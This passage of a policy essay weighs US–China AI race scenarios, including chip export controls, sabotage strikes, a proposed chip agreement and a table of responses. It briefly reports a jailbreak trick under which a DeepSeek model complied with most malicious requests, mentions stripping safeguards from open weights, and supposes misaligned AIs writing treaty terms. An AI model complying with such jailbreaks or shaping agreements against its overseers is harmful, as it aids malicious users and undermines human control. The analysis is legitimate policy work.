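*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of war in a world of mutual sabotage as high, the risk of losing control of AI as medium, and the risk of misuse as low. An actual attack would probably be worse than the threat of one, because the surviving projects would have strong reasons to hide and few people would trust a new treaty.

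The attack might not need to be nuclear. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a government would be more willing to try a limited strike using conventional weapons or hacking, because it could hope to keep the conflict contained. The paper describes three ways the United States could build superintelligence without a serious risk of such a conflict: its rivals don't realise what is coming, it deceives them, or China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning the race itself. The third requires a race so close that neither side has time to spare for safety. A larger lead would give the leader time to pause, but it would also make an attack more tempting.

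### What if China could get more chips?

Most scenarios don't include a world where Washington loosens the controls. In that world, China might be less hostile but closer behind.

Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter, makes the strongest case for keeping the controls tight. It worries that a close race would discourage testing and that governments might be afraid to regulate, and it thinks Chinese labs are less careful. In 2025 only three of the top 13 Chinese labs had published any results of safety tests. When American government testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Chinese labs also often publish their models' weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards. With fewer chips, these labs would take longer to build a really dangerous model,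 and the Chinese government would have less computing power for surveillance and war.

The best argument for looser controls is that a Chinese government able to buy chips has less reason to expect permanent inferiority, and so less reason to pool its labs in secret, order a risky theft or attack Taiwan. It would also have more to lose from a war that stopped the supply, and Chinese researchers who favour caution might find it easier to be heard. Denial may also slow China less than its supporters hope. A Brookings Institution essay cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* suggests that the controls may be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use compute more efficiently. Anthropic replies that finding more efficient methods itself takes compute.

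Both sides may be exaggerating how much the controls change. By the AI Futures Project's figures, the controls raise American compute from about 4 times China's to 6.4 times. If the compute behind the best models grows fourfold a year, those ratios correspond to leads of about 12 and 16 months. The real lead is shorter, because ideas leak and China can copy American models. But by this rough calculation, the controls add about four months to the lead, which is as long as the pause in the example.

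Four months could matter a great deal if a developer used them to fix a misaligned model. If it used them to race further ahead, the controls would have alarmed China for little gain in safety. Loosening the controls might not reassure China much, since most of the gap would remain. Beijing has turned down most of the chips it could have bought this year, so a real test of looser controls would probably also have to allow remote access to chips or sales of chipmaking machines.

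*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a middle way, a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which the controls could loosen in return for verifiable assurances. It accepts that the scheme could create a hierarchy of countries, encourage smuggling and add to tension with China. Its main defence is that the agreement would give China a way to regain access to advanced chips, which the controls at the time did not. The agreement would also tie China's access to the safety of what it builds, but it would depend on the same unfinished verification technology as a pause.

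| Response | Safety gain | Safety loss | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Fewer sites to guard and inspect, and no race between Chinese labs | Secrecy, fewer critics, concentrated power, one big target | Weak: mostly arguments about American projects |
| Theft | No American monopoly, and less reason for China to attack | A shorter lead, a second operator, more secrecy | Fair on the lost lead, weak on how a thief would run the model |
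| Racing | Perhaps a shorter period of dangerous uncertainty | Less testing in both countries, and pauses that cost the leader more | Fair that the pressure exists, weak on how much danger it adds |
| Agreement | Time for safety work without losing a lead | False confidence if a country cheats or misaligned AIs write the terms | Weak: nuclear treaties are the nearest precedent |
| Force | Slower AI development almost everywhere | War, hidden projects, more military power in the hands of AI | Strong on the harm of war, weak on the length and use of the delay |
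| For comparison: looser controls | Less reason for China to steal or attack | A closer race, and more compute for less careful labs | Weak: few scenarios or games include it |
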